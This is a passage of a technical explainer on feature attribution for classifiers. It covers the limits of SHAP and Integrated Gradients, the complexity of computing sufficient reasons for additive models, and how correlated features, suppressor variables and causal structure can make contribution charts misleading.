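| 39.0 °C | 2.0 | 2.0 |
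| 39.5 °C | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Curves A and B both give a patient at 39 °C a temperature contribution of 2.0. If the fever gets worse, the score rises with curve A and falls with curve B. The contribution depends only on the curve's heights at 37 °C and 39 °C, so it can't show whether the curve is rising or falling at 39 °C.

The theorem assumes that some of the baseline data lie outside the small range the person is asking about, and that the set of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with linear pieces outside it. The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the case, then changes the slope of a linear piece elsewhere until the average over the baseline data gives the desired attribution.

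Neither assumption requires interactions. Every model that the proof constructs is a sum of one-feature functions, so the result applies to generalized additive models with sufficiently flexible curves. It does not apply to linear models, because a single slope determines both the contribution and the effect of a small change. In a one-feature example from Kumar and colleagues, the score is 2 − (x − 1)² and x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person at x = 1 gets a SHAP value of +2. The score is at its maximum there, so increasing x would lower it, although a reader might take the positive SHAP value to mean the opposite.

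In an additive classifier, a plot of f_j for temperature shows how a change in temperature would affect any patient's score. With interactions, the plot would have to be redrawn for each combination of the other features.

A worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and explained 20 test cases per network. They used the explanations to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and to identify features whose changes made the output vary more than changes to 80% of other features did. The changes covered up to 10% of the feature's range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets,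 but every method was close to random guessing on images.

These tasks favour methods that look at inputs close to the case, whereas SHAP was designed to compare the case with a whole population. But people use SHAP to predict the effects of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. A safer approach is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a small sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

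SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, but a reader can infer little from the result. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem, as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is therefore not quite accurate.

### Correct answers to another question

A defender of these methods can reply that the numbers are correct answers to a particular question. Sarpong and Commey make this argument about the product x_1 x_2, where the attributions (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1) are both valid because they compare the case with different baselines. The same reply applies to the theorem, because SHAP explains why a score differs from the average, whereas the doctor wanted to know what would happen next.

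The reply is right, but the question is harder to state when features interact. In an additive score, the Integrated Gradients value for feature j is exactly how much the score would fall if that feature alone returned to its baseline. In the product, each feature gets 1/2, yet returning either one to 0 lowers the score by 1. The 1/2 is an average over hypothetical changes, and no single change to the case produces it.

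Bordt and von Luxburg describe precisely what SHAP averages. Any choice of v(S) splits the score into one-feature terms, pair terms and so on. The SHAP value of feature j is then

φ_j = f_j + ½ × (all pair terms with j) + ⅓ × (all three-feature terms with j) + ...

SHAP divides each joint effect equally among the features involved. An additive score has no joint effects, so SHAP recovers each feature's own term, f_j. For a non-additive score, a feature's shares of different joint effects can have opposite signs and cancel, so a feature with several strong interactions can get a value of zero.

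The formula also shows that an additive and a non-additive classifier can have the same SHAP values for a patient. The decision tree in the previous section had the score T + 2TO, where T stands for fever and O for low oxygen. For a patient with both, compared with a patient who has neither, the SHAP values are 2 for fever and 1 for low oxygen. The additive score 2T + O gives the same values. But for a patient with low oxygen and no fever, the tree's score is 0 and the additive score is 1.

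### Explanations with joint effects

One fix is to report joint effects separately. Bordt and von Luxburg do this with n-Shapley values, which assign a number to every group of up to n features. When n = 1, these are the ordinary SHAP values. For the tree above, n = 2 gives 1 to fever, 0 to low oxygen and 2 to the pair, which distinguishes the tree from the additive score. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, with independent replacement, n-Shapley values recover any model with no interactions among more than n features.

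If the order is too low, the leftover effects still have to go somewhere. These are the n-Shapley values for x_1 x_2 x_3 at (1, 1, 1), measured from (0, 0, 0):

| Order of the explanation | Each single feature | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | | |
| 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 1. The model has no separate feature effects, but at order two each feature seems to lower the score by itself, so a user who stops at pairs could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

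*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* treats feature j's Integrated Gradients number as a function of the case and applies Integrated Gradients again to that function. This gives a number a_ij for every pair of features, including each feature paired with itself. For any score, the entries for feature j add up to its ordinary Integrated Gradients number. For an additive score, a_jj is f_j(x_j) minus its value at the baseline, and all the other entries are zero.

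In one test, 500 cases were generated from a formula with eight features, including the terms 3x_1 x_2 x_3 and x_5 x_6. A model trained on them showed the expected interactions at orders two and three. But the method doesn't isolate joint effects. For x_1 x_2 at (1, 1), measured from (0, 0), all four entries are 1/4, so half of the total appears as separate effects of x_1 and x_2. Order-two Shapley values assign the whole effect to the pair, so the share of this prediction attributed to interactions is 50% under one method and 100% under the other.

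Either approach makes the explanation much longer. With 30 features, SHAP gives 30 numbers, order-two Shapley values give 465, and order-three values give 4,525. Large joint effects are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard patterns, in which the output depends on all the chosen features together. They could measure a three-feature effect precisely, but a seven-feature effect would have needed a prohibitive number of samples. With too few samples, false effects appeared for smaller groups of features.

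A classifier with many interactions can still be easy to explain. In Bordt and von Luxburg's comparison of four kinds of classifier, nearest neighbours had very high-order interactions and tended to be less accurate than the additive model. A list of those interactions would be almost unreadable, but a doctor could understand a nearest-neighbour decision by looking at the few stored patients most similar to the current one.

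## Does additivity make explanations easier to compute?

Additivity makes some explanations much easier to compute, but not all. It helps most with sufficient reasons, which name features without giving them numbers. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose present values fix the predicted label, whatever values the other features take within a permitted range. If a fever and low oxygen are a sufficient reason for the label "pneumonia", correcting other values in the patient's record within that range would not change the label. All the features together are always a sufficient reason, so people look for the smallest one.

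### The greedy method

Suppose a classifier with four features gives a patient a score 3 points above the threshold. This lead is the margin. For each feature, we work out the most it could lower the score:

loss of feature j = f_j(x_j) − the lowest value of f_j in the permitted range

Freeing a feature means letting it take any permitted value. The greedy method frees features one at a time, starting with the smallest loss, and stops before the total loss exceeds the margin. Here the losses are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.

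| Feature to free next | Loss | Total loss | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The method frees A and B and keeps C and D. No smaller set of kept features would be enough, because freeing any three features can lower the score by at least 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 3.5 points.

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, proved that this method finds a smallest sufficient reason for any naive Bayes or linear classifier. Sorting the losses takes most of the time, so the running time grows like n log n for n features. Earlier algorithms for naive Bayes took exponential time and memory in the worst case.

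In one example, a naive Bayes classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young or older from the stations they like. One listener gets a score of 2.56 in favour of "young".

| Station | Young people who like it | Older people who like it | This listener | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3% | likes it | 6.43 |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | doesn't | 5.90 |
| 3 | 2% | 34% | likes it | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | doesn't | 2.49 |

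Freeing stations 3 and 4 can lower the score for "young" by at most 2.49, just under the margin. Liking station 1 and not liking station 2 are therefore enough for the label "young". Station 3 adds nothing to the possible drop because the listener's answer already counts against "young" as much as it can. The sufficient reason leaves out station 3, even though its bar in a bar chart (2.83 against the label) would be almost as long as station 2's (2.95 for the label).

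A prediction can have many sufficient reasons. Marques-Silva and colleagues also list every minimal one, meaning every sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any one is removed. Across 37 datasets, they found an average of about 29,000 per prediction, even though they stopped counting at a million. If a user sees only one of these sets, the features outside it may still be important.

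The greedy method fails when features interact because the losses from freeing single features no longer add. Suppose the score is 1 if a patient has a fever, low oxygen or both, and −1 otherwise. For a patient with both, freeing either feature alone doesn't lower the score, so the method would free both. But freeing both can lower the score by 2, which changes the label. A program then has to examine sets of features instead of single ones, and 20 features form more than a million sets.

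### Which questions are hard?

Computer scientists group problems into classes by how much work they take as the input grows:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size.
- NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a program can quickly check a proof of "yes".
- coNP contains those for which it can quickly check a proof of "no".
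- Σ2P contains questions of the form "Is there a choice that works against every possible response?"
- #P contains problems that ask how many solutions there are.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that no algorithm can quickly solve every case of a problem that is hard for any of the last four classes, though many cases may be quick to solve.

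*Additive Models Explained* classifies how hard it is to answer several questions about a prediction for different kinds of additive model. The table shows its main results next to earlier ones for ordinary neural networks. "Easy" means solvable in polynomial time.

| Question | Additive, few values per feature | Additive, splines, continuous features | Additive, neural networks, continuous features | Ordinary neural network |
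|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| How small can a sufficient reason be? | Easy | Easy | coNP-hard | Σ2P-complete |
| How few features could change the label? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Does a feature never affect the label? | coNP-complete | Easy | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| What share of completions keep the label? | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
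| What are the SHAP values of the label? | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| What are the SHAP values of the score? | Easy | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For the top three questions, the hard part is finding the lowest or highest point of each curve. If a feature has only a few possible values, a program can try them all. A cubic spline is also easy, because a program can calculate the turning points of each piece, even when the feature takes whole numbers in a range too long to list. Spline models with such features therefore have the same entries as the first column of results.

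A neural network with one input can have far more pieces. Each layer can fold the input range in half, so 30 small layers can produce over a billion straight segments. Additivity still makes the smallest sufficient reason easier to compute, because a program can rank the features separately instead of searching through sets of them. For the other questions in the table, additive neural networks with continuous features are in the same complexity class as ordinary ones.

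*Additive Models Explained* lists explanations as equally hard to compute for explainable boosting machines and neural additive models. That shouldn't apply to ordinary explainable boosting machines, whose trees split a feature at thresholds. Each feature's curve then has at most one more step than its trees have splits, so a program can check every step. Explanations would be that hard to compute only if the trees used more complicated tests on a single feature's value.

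Checking whether a feature never affects the label is unusual because it can be easier with continuous features. With continuous spline curves, the total from the other features can take every value between its lowest and its highest, so a program only has to check whether this range includes a total at which the feature would change the label. When each feature has only a few possible values, the possible totals have gaps. The program then has to find out whether any combination of values gives such a total, which is much like finding coins that add up to an exact amount.

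Counting completions is hard even for a linear classifier, because the program has to count the combinations of feature values whose total clears the threshold. Rounding the weights to small whole numbers makes the count manageable. With thirty yes-or-no features and weights from −100 to 100, there are at most 3,001 different totals. The program can add one feature at a time and record how many combinations produce each total, which takes roughly 90,000 steps. A credit scorecard with whole-number points is therefore easier to analyse than a logistic regression whose weights have many decimal places.

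### SHAP values of scores, labels and probabilities

For an additive score with independent features, a SHAP value is f_j(x_j) minus the average of f_j, so a program needs only one average per feature. SHAP values for the label are harder to compute because the label depends on whether the whole sum clears the threshold. They add up to the label minus its average over all cases, so a fast way to compute them would also give that average quickly. The average is the share of cases that the classifier labels positive, and finding it is the same counting problem as before.

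Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2021) that, when features are independent, a function's SHAP values are easy to compute if and only if its average is easy to compute. To get the SHAP values of a function with n features, their method calculates the average under n + 1 different sets of feature probabilities and solves a system of linear equations.

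Computing exact SHAP values for the probability from logistic regression or naive Bayes is #P-hard, even if every feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both classifiers are additive in log-odds, where SHAP values are easy to compute, but converting log-odds to a probability makes each feature's effect depend on all the others. A good approximation still takes little compute, since averaging the probability over 10,000 random cases usually gives the mean to within one percentage point.

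SHAP values are also easy to compute for random forests and boosted trees, by the same theorem, although these models can contain many interactions. The average of a sum of trees is the sum of the trees' averages, and each tree's average is a sum over its leaves. *Additive Models Explained* lists computing SHAP values for the scores of tree ensembles as #P-complete, which conflicts with this argument. The computation would probably be hard if the trees voted on a label, because a vote has a threshold.

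If SHAP uses conditional expectations, correlated features make SHAP values hard to compute for even the simplest function. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that when the data follow a naive Bayes model, it is NP-hard to decide whether a SHAP value exceeds a given number, even for a function that just returns one feature. That function has no interactions, so the difficulty comes entirely from the data. For an additive score, replacing features independently avoids this difficulty.

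### Certified explanations of neural additive models

To prove that a set of features is sufficient for a neural network, researchers use a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network's output for every input in a range. For example, it can prove that a temperature curve never falls below −1 between 38 °C and 39 °C. Each request for a proof is called a verification query. A query can take exponential time in the worst case, so the number and size of the queries affect how long an explanation takes to compute.

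Bassan and colleagues adapted the greedy method to neural additive models, which use a separate network for each feature. They let the free features vary only within a small distance of their current values. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit for each loss instead of calculating it exactly. The verifier checks whether the curve stays above a chosen midpoint, and each answer halves the gap between the limits. The halving stops once the loss ranges for different features no longer overlap, because the method only needs the order of the losses.

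The algorithm then does a binary search over this order. It fixes the features with the largest losses and uses the verifier to check whether they are sufficient. If they are, it tries fewer; otherwise, it tries more.

Suppose there are 20 features, and each gap has to shrink from 8 points to about 0.01, which takes ten halvings.

| What the algorithm queries | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| One-feature networks, in total | 200 |
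| One-feature networks, per processor, with 20 processors | 10 |
| The whole model | about 5 |

Bassan and colleagues describe the number of queries as logarithmic in the number of features, while Refaeli and colleagues describe the same algorithm as needing a linear number. Both are correct, because Bassan and colleagues count only queries to the whole model. They count queries to the one-feature networks separately, as work that can run in parallel. Refaeli and colleagues give the worst-case limit, which covers models where two losses are almost equal and the halving takes much longer. That limit is linear in the number of bits needed to write down the model, not in the number of features.

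Bassan and colleagues compared their algorithm with a simpler greedy search that starts with all the features and drops each one if the verifier confirms that the rest are still sufficient. The number of features the search drops depends on the order in which it tries them. With a margin of 3 and losses of 3, 1, 1 and 1, it drops one feature if it tries the largest loss first and three if it tries the small ones first. The table gives the average number of features kept and the average time.

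| Dataset | New algorithm | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 in 36 s | 16.6 in 635 s | 16.3 in 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 in 133 s | 12.4 in 474 s | 3.8 in 408 s |
| HELOC (credit) | 5.6 in 318 s | 15.6 in 146 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

The new algorithm finds the smallest sets by design. It was much faster on two datasets, but slower than both greedy searches on HELOC. On Credit, trying the least sensitive features first gave sets almost as small as the new algorithm's.

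They also replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 seconds per explanation on Credit and 7 on HELOC, but the verifier could confirm only 31% and 25% of the resulting explanations. A dip between samples can make a feature look safe to free. Some of the failures may instead come from the verifier's time limits and numerical tolerances.

### When the model has interactions

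Interactions bring back the full difficulty of ordinary neural networks. Refaeli and colleagues presented a theorem that finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ2P-hard for neural additive models with interactions, even if no term can contain more than some fixed number of features. The proof turns logical formulas into scores. For example, the earlier alarm for pairs of symptoms becomes

−0.5 + fever × low oxygen + chest pain × fast pulse

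This score is positive exactly when the alarm sounds. A formula can list any number of such combinations without making the individual terms larger.

The written proof needs a repair because it limits how many features each term can contain but also requires one term to contain all of them. An encoding with at most three features per term avoids this problem. It represents each yes-or-no choice by a pair of features that both equal 1 in the case being explained, and it subtracts a large penalty if both become 0. Every sufficient reason must therefore fix at least one feature from each pair. If only one per pair may be fixed, that feature determines the choice. The question is then whether some set of choices keeps a formula true whatever values the free features take, which is a standard Σ2P-complete problem.

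Refaeli and colleagues found two ways around the hardness. One is to use a sparse model, whose features interact only within small groups. Losses from different groups add, so the algorithm can treat each group like a single feature in an additive model. It estimates the loss for every combination of free features within a group, which is 15 combinations for a group of four. An optimization program then finds the smallest sufficient reason.

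The other is to ask for a stronger guarantee that is easier to check. Suppose two terms share feature x_2, which is free:

| | x_2 = 0 | x_2 = 1 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with x_1 and x_2 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Term with x_2 and x_3 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | −4 |

The real score is always 1, so fixing x_1 and x_3 is sufficient. The stronger condition lets each term use a different value of x_2, which allows a total of −4, so this set fails it. Any set that meets the stronger condition is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may contain more features than necessary. In both approaches, the number of verification rounds grows at most linearly with the size of the model in bits, though each round can still be slow.

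The experiments used sparse models with pair terms on nine datasets and let each continuous feature vary by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. For four of these datasets, the table shows the average percentage of features kept and the average time.

| Dataset | New algorithm | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 31.3% in 216 s | 66.3% in 3,064 s | 54.8% in 1,620 s |
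| HELOC | 21.1% in 710 s | 55.2% in 2,991 s | 62.3% in 3,216 s |
| COMPAS | 19.7% in 40 s | 31.5% in 1,334 s | 23.7% in 168 s |
| California Housing | 15.7% in 50 s | 16.9% in 10 s | 15.8% in 10 s |

On German Credit, which has 20 features, the new algorithm kept about 6, compared with 13 and 11 for the greedy searches. Some of that gap may come from greedy searches that ran out of time, since their average times are long. On California Housing, which has 8 features, greedy search was faster and kept almost as few features.

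Explanations with the stronger guarantee were not as short. For a German Credit model with every possible pair term, they kept 64.9% of the features, or about 13. The greedy searches kept 77.7% and 73.9%, but the fixed-order search finished for only 4 of the 200 applicants.

The length of an explanation also depends on how far the features are allowed to vary. On Heart Disease, explanations with the stronger guarantee kept an average of 3.8 of the 13 features when continuous features could vary only slightly. When those features could take any value in the range of the training data, the average rose to 8.0. A short certified explanation may therefore hold only under small changes or measurement errors.

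Refaeli and colleagues also ran their algorithms on strictly additive models, which shows how much harder interactions make explanations to compute. Each cell gives the average number of features kept and the average time.

| Dataset | Additive | Sparse pairs | All pairs, stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 1.7 in 1.7 s | 2.8 in 243 s | 4.0 in 61 s |
| California Housing | 1.2 in 5.8 s | 1.3 in 50 s | 1.6 in 72 s |
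| COMPAS | 3.7 in 3.9 s | 2.6 in 40 s | 6.6 in 26 s |
| Heart Disease | 2.9 in 1.1 s | 2.5 in 183 s | 3.8 in 131 s |

Explaining the additive models was about 9 to 170 times faster than explaining the sparse ones, but the additive explanations weren't always shorter. On COMPAS and Heart Disease, the sparse models needed fewer features to determine the label.

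## What can contributions fail to show even when the classifier is additive?

In an additive classifier, a feature's contribution is how much it adds to the score relative to a chosen reference. But people often want to know whether the feature is related to the disease or whether changing it would help the patient. Contributions can mislead them on both questions, often because features are correlated.

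### Counting the same evidence twice

In the earlier hospital example, a fever was four times as common with pneumonia as without it, so it adds 1.39 to a naive Bayes score. If the database also stores the fever reading under another name, naive Bayes estimates the copy's term from the same counts and adds 1.39 again.

| Copies of the fever feature | Total contribution | Probability of pneumonia |
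|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.77 | 94% |
| 3 | 4.16 | 98% |

The correct probability is 80% in every row. If other evidence contributed −2, one copy would give the label "no pneumonia" and two would give "pneumonia". Collecting data from more patients doesn't help, because each term is already right for its own feature and the error comes from adding them. Removing the extra copies fixes this, as does using a method that fits all the weights together.

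### Dividing one weight between two copies

Logistic regression avoids the double counting, but it can divide the weight between the copies in any proportion. With fever coded as 0 or 1, its weight was 2.77. Any two weights that sum to 2.77 give every patient the same score as before, so the data don't determine the split. A penalty on large weights may determine it. The L1 penalty adds up the weights' absolute sizes, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares.

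| Weight of fever | Weight of the copy | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 0 | 2.77 | 7.7 |
| 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 3.8 |
| 5.00 | −2.23 | 7.23 | 30.0 |

The L2 penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. The L1 penalty rules out weights with opposite signs but is the same for the top two rows, so the result depends on the software. In the bottom row, a patient with a fever has a bar of −2.23 for the copy, as though the same fever were also evidence against pneumonia.

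Units can also affect how the contribution is split between features, as they did for the SVM. Suppose the features are degrees Celsius above 37 and degrees Fahrenheit above 98.6, and their contributions should total 1 point per degree Celsius. With L1, the whole contribution goes to Fahrenheit, because its larger numbers need a smaller weight. With L2, 76% goes to Fahrenheit and 24% to Celsius. Putting both features on a common scale again removes the effect of units.

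The safest remedy is to draw one bar for the whole group of copies, since its length is the same however the weight is split among them. The separate weights matter only if the copies differ. For example, if the second reading wrongly changed to "no fever", the classifier in the bottom row would give fever 5 points instead of 2.77.

### Curves that the data can't determine

Concurvity is the same problem for curves. Combining the curves of other features can nearly reproduce one feature's curve. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) review several ways a model's curves can fail to be unique in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. They urge restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use.

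Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on records from 2026 that contain each patient's age and year of birth. If we ignore birthdays, the two always sum to 2026. For each patient in the data, these three formulas give the same score, apart from a constant. The last two columns show the contributions for a 70-year-old relative to a 50-year-old.

| Points per year of age | Points per later year of birth | Age | Year of birth |
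|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

The uniqueness proof doesn't apply here because the features never vary separately. The formulas stop agreeing in 2027, when the patient is a year older but has the same year of birth. The score then rises by 0.02, 0 or 0.05, depending on the formula. Records from several years would have shown which formula fits.

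Strong correlation between features is enough to cause a milder version of this problem. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) gives the example of average rooms and average bedrooms in housing data, which have a correlation above 0.8. If we add a function to the rooms curve and subtract its best estimate based on bedrooms from the bedrooms curve, both curves change but the model's predictions hardly change. Even so, four ways of fitting an additive model produced very similar curves in the paper's benchmark. This agreement is reassuring, but different methods could also agree because they choose in the same way among curves that give nearly the same predictions.

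*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes penalizing correlation between the features' contributions during training. In the hospital example, the penalty would favour the formulas that use only age or only year of birth. The chart would be easier to read, but the choice between age and year of birth would still be arbitrary.

### Rankings that change with retraining

When features are correlated, their order of importance can also depend on chance. Suppose two features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and both are equally related to the class. One training run produces the score 2x_1 + x_2 and another produces x_1 + 2x_2. The two scores have a correlation of 0.988 and are equally accurate, but the order of importance is reversed.

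*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of features by overall importance can avoid this problem and still have three desirable properties. One measure of overall importance is the average length of a feature's bar across all cases.

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j is more important in that model.
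- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

Suppose j is more important in one model and k is more important in another. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it uses that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model in which k is more important. If it puts k above j instead, it is unfaithful to the other model.

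The proof assumes that training can produce models that rank two features in opposite orders, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. They also show that two such models are equally good if swapping the features leaves the joint distribution of the features and the class unchanged, because swapping their roles in a model then reverses their order without changing its expected error. This is a strong condition that correlated features may not meet. In one of their examples, a credit model, either income or debt-to-income ratio can rank first. Those features are correlated, but one could still be a better predictor than the other, and with enough data it might consistently rank higher.

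The stability of the ranking also depends on the training method. Retraining a linear SVM or an L2-penalized logistic regression on the same data gives the same weights, so only new data can change the ranking. Neural additive models start from random weights, so their rankings can change even when the data stays the same. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

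Their remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. It trains many models with different random seeds, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports a tie when the remaining difference between two features could be noise. In the example above, both features average 1.5 and tie. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.7, the order of two correlated features differed in 16.4% of comparisons between single models and 3.1% of comparisons between averages of 25 models.

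DASH needs more models to rank two features when their importances are close. To get the order right 95% of the time, it needs about 2.71(σ/Δ)² models, where Δ is the average difference in importance between the two features and σ is how much that difference varies between models. For two tumour measurements in a breast cancer dataset, Δ/σ was about 0.15, so DASH would need about 120 models.

Averaging over training runs also means the explanation no longer describes one particular model. A rejected loan applicant needs the contributions from the model the bank used, even if another training run would have ranked them differently. The average is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which features tend to matter for this kind of prediction.

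### Features that cancel noise

A feature can have a large weight even if it is unrelated to the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. One picks up a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the weights are 1 and −1. If the signal is 2 and the heartbeat is 5, the contributions are +7 and −5. A surgeon who used these contributions to locate the brain signal would wrongly look for it at the second channel as well as the first.

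Statisticians call the heartbeat channel a suppressor variable. In another of the paper's examples, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. Alone, the informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the uninformative one 0.04. Together they reach 0.92, so the large weight is not a training error. The uninformative channel varies less, so its bars would typically be less than half as long as the other channel's, but still far from zero.

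Haufe and colleagues calculate the covariance of each channel with the classifier's score to find out which channels contain the signal. These covariances form an activation pattern. The heartbeat doesn't vary with the recovered signal, so its entry in the pattern is zero. Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels and measured how well different quantities matched the true pattern of the signal.

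| Quantity | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights with an L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights with an L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Activation patterns | 0.96–0.99 |

Penalties helped but didn't solve the problem, because a classifier still needs the suppressor to remove noise. The covariance between each channel and the label worked about as well as the activation patterns, and it doesn't require a classifier.

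Popular explanation methods have the same limitation. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for a two-feature problem and found that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero value. For an additive score, that value correctly describes the classifier, because changing the suppressor alone changes the score. An engineer needs this information to know what happens if the heartbeat sensor fails.

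Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that for most uses of explanations, a method should identify a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Otherwise, a doctor might reject a good classifier for using an apparently irrelevant feature. For example, a disease might raise blood pressure and be equally common at all ages. A good classifier would still use age, because normal blood pressure rises with age, and the classifier's chart for age would show old age as evidence against the disease.

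The problem remains when each feature's contribution is a curve. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends activation patterns to generalized additive models with a method called PatternGAM, which uses the covariance of the score with f_j(x_j) instead of with x_j. This matters for features such as temperature, where both high and low values can be dangerous. The two effects can cancel in the covariance with temperature, but not in the covariance with a curve that is high at both ends. In a 2026 presentation of this work, Clark and colleagues also showed a model of hospital deaths in which one feature was somewhat informative by itself, but the model used it in the opposite direction.

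Removing a feature that scores zero on such a check can still make the classifier worse. In the earlier example, removing the uninformative channel would lower the correlation with the class from 0.92 to 0.83.

### A bar without its curve

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that a feature's contribution can't show whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the score. The earlier one-feature score from Kumar and colleagues, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², is an example. When x follows a standard normal distribution, the average score is 0, so each person's contribution equals their score.

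| x | Contribution | Slope of the curve | Effect of raising x by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +2 | +0.19 |
| 1 | +2 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | −0.21 |
| 2.41 | 0 | −2.83 | −0.29 |

The people at 0 and 2 have identical bars, but raising x helps one and hurts the other. The person at 2.41 has no bar, although their score is the most sensitive to a change in x. Drawing the feature's curve beside the bar and marking the person's position on it can show these differences.

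### Features built from other features

A model can be additive in its inputs without being additive in the quantities that someone measured. Let x_1 be 1 for a patient with a fever and x_2 be 1 for a patient with low oxygen. An analyst adds a third column, x_3 = x_1 x_2, and trains a logistic regression that produces the score

g = −2 + x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3

For a patient with both symptoms, the bars are 1, 1 and 2, and the score is 2. Without the fever, x_3 would also become 0, so the score would fall to −1 and the label would change. Going by the fever bar alone, the score would fall only to 1, still on the side of pneumonia. The two symptoms interact in this model, but the bars don't show it because the interaction has its own column, x_3.

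With such columns, SHAP also always creates impossible cases when it replaces features independently, as Kumar and colleagues point out. In this example, it may score a patient who has a fever and low oxygen but whose x_3 is 0.

The remedy is to group the terms by the measurements they use. For example, terms in x and x² can share a curve. The score in the previous table equals 1 + 2x − x², so a logistic regression with separate columns for x and x² could produce it. Relative to the averages, the bars for a person at x = 2 would be +4 and −3, which add up to the single contribution of +1. A term such as x_1 x_2, or a ratio such as debt divided by income, uses two measurements and needs a heat map.

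### Evidence and causes

Even a complete set of curves describes how the score responds to its inputs, which can differ from how the world responds to a treatment. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their simplified model,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × grams of carbohydrate + 40 if the patient has diabetes + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible classifier, which is additive in log-odds:

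g = −43.73 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate

The negative weight on breakfast corrects for the effect of food on glucose, since a high reading after a large breakfast is weaker evidence of diabetes. It also makes a large breakfast look protective, which it isn't. The table compares editing the breakfast entry in the patient's record with eating a larger breakfast.

| | Glucose | Carbohydrate | Score | Probability of diabetes |
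|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 130 | 50 g | 0.27 | 57% |
| Only the breakfast entry changes | 130 | 80 g | −4.53 | 1% |
| The patient eats 30 g more | 142 | 80 g | 0.27 | 57% |

Eating 30 g more raises glucose by 12. The glucose bar grows by 4.8 and the breakfast bar falls by 4.8, so the score stays the same. Someone who read only the breakfast bar would expect the extra food to lower the probability from 57% to 1%.

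Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that uses a diagram of what causes what. Their method calculates breakfast's contribution by considering what would happen if someone set the glucose level instead of observing it. Setting the level breaks the link that made breakfast seem informative, so breakfast gets no credit. The method needs a correct diagram, which the training data generally can't provide.

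Glucose still gets credit under this method because it is still evidence of diabetes, but that doesn't make it a cause. In this model, a drug that lowered the patient's glucose from 130 to 100 would reduce the score by 12 points and change the label to "no diabetes", but the patient would still have the disease.
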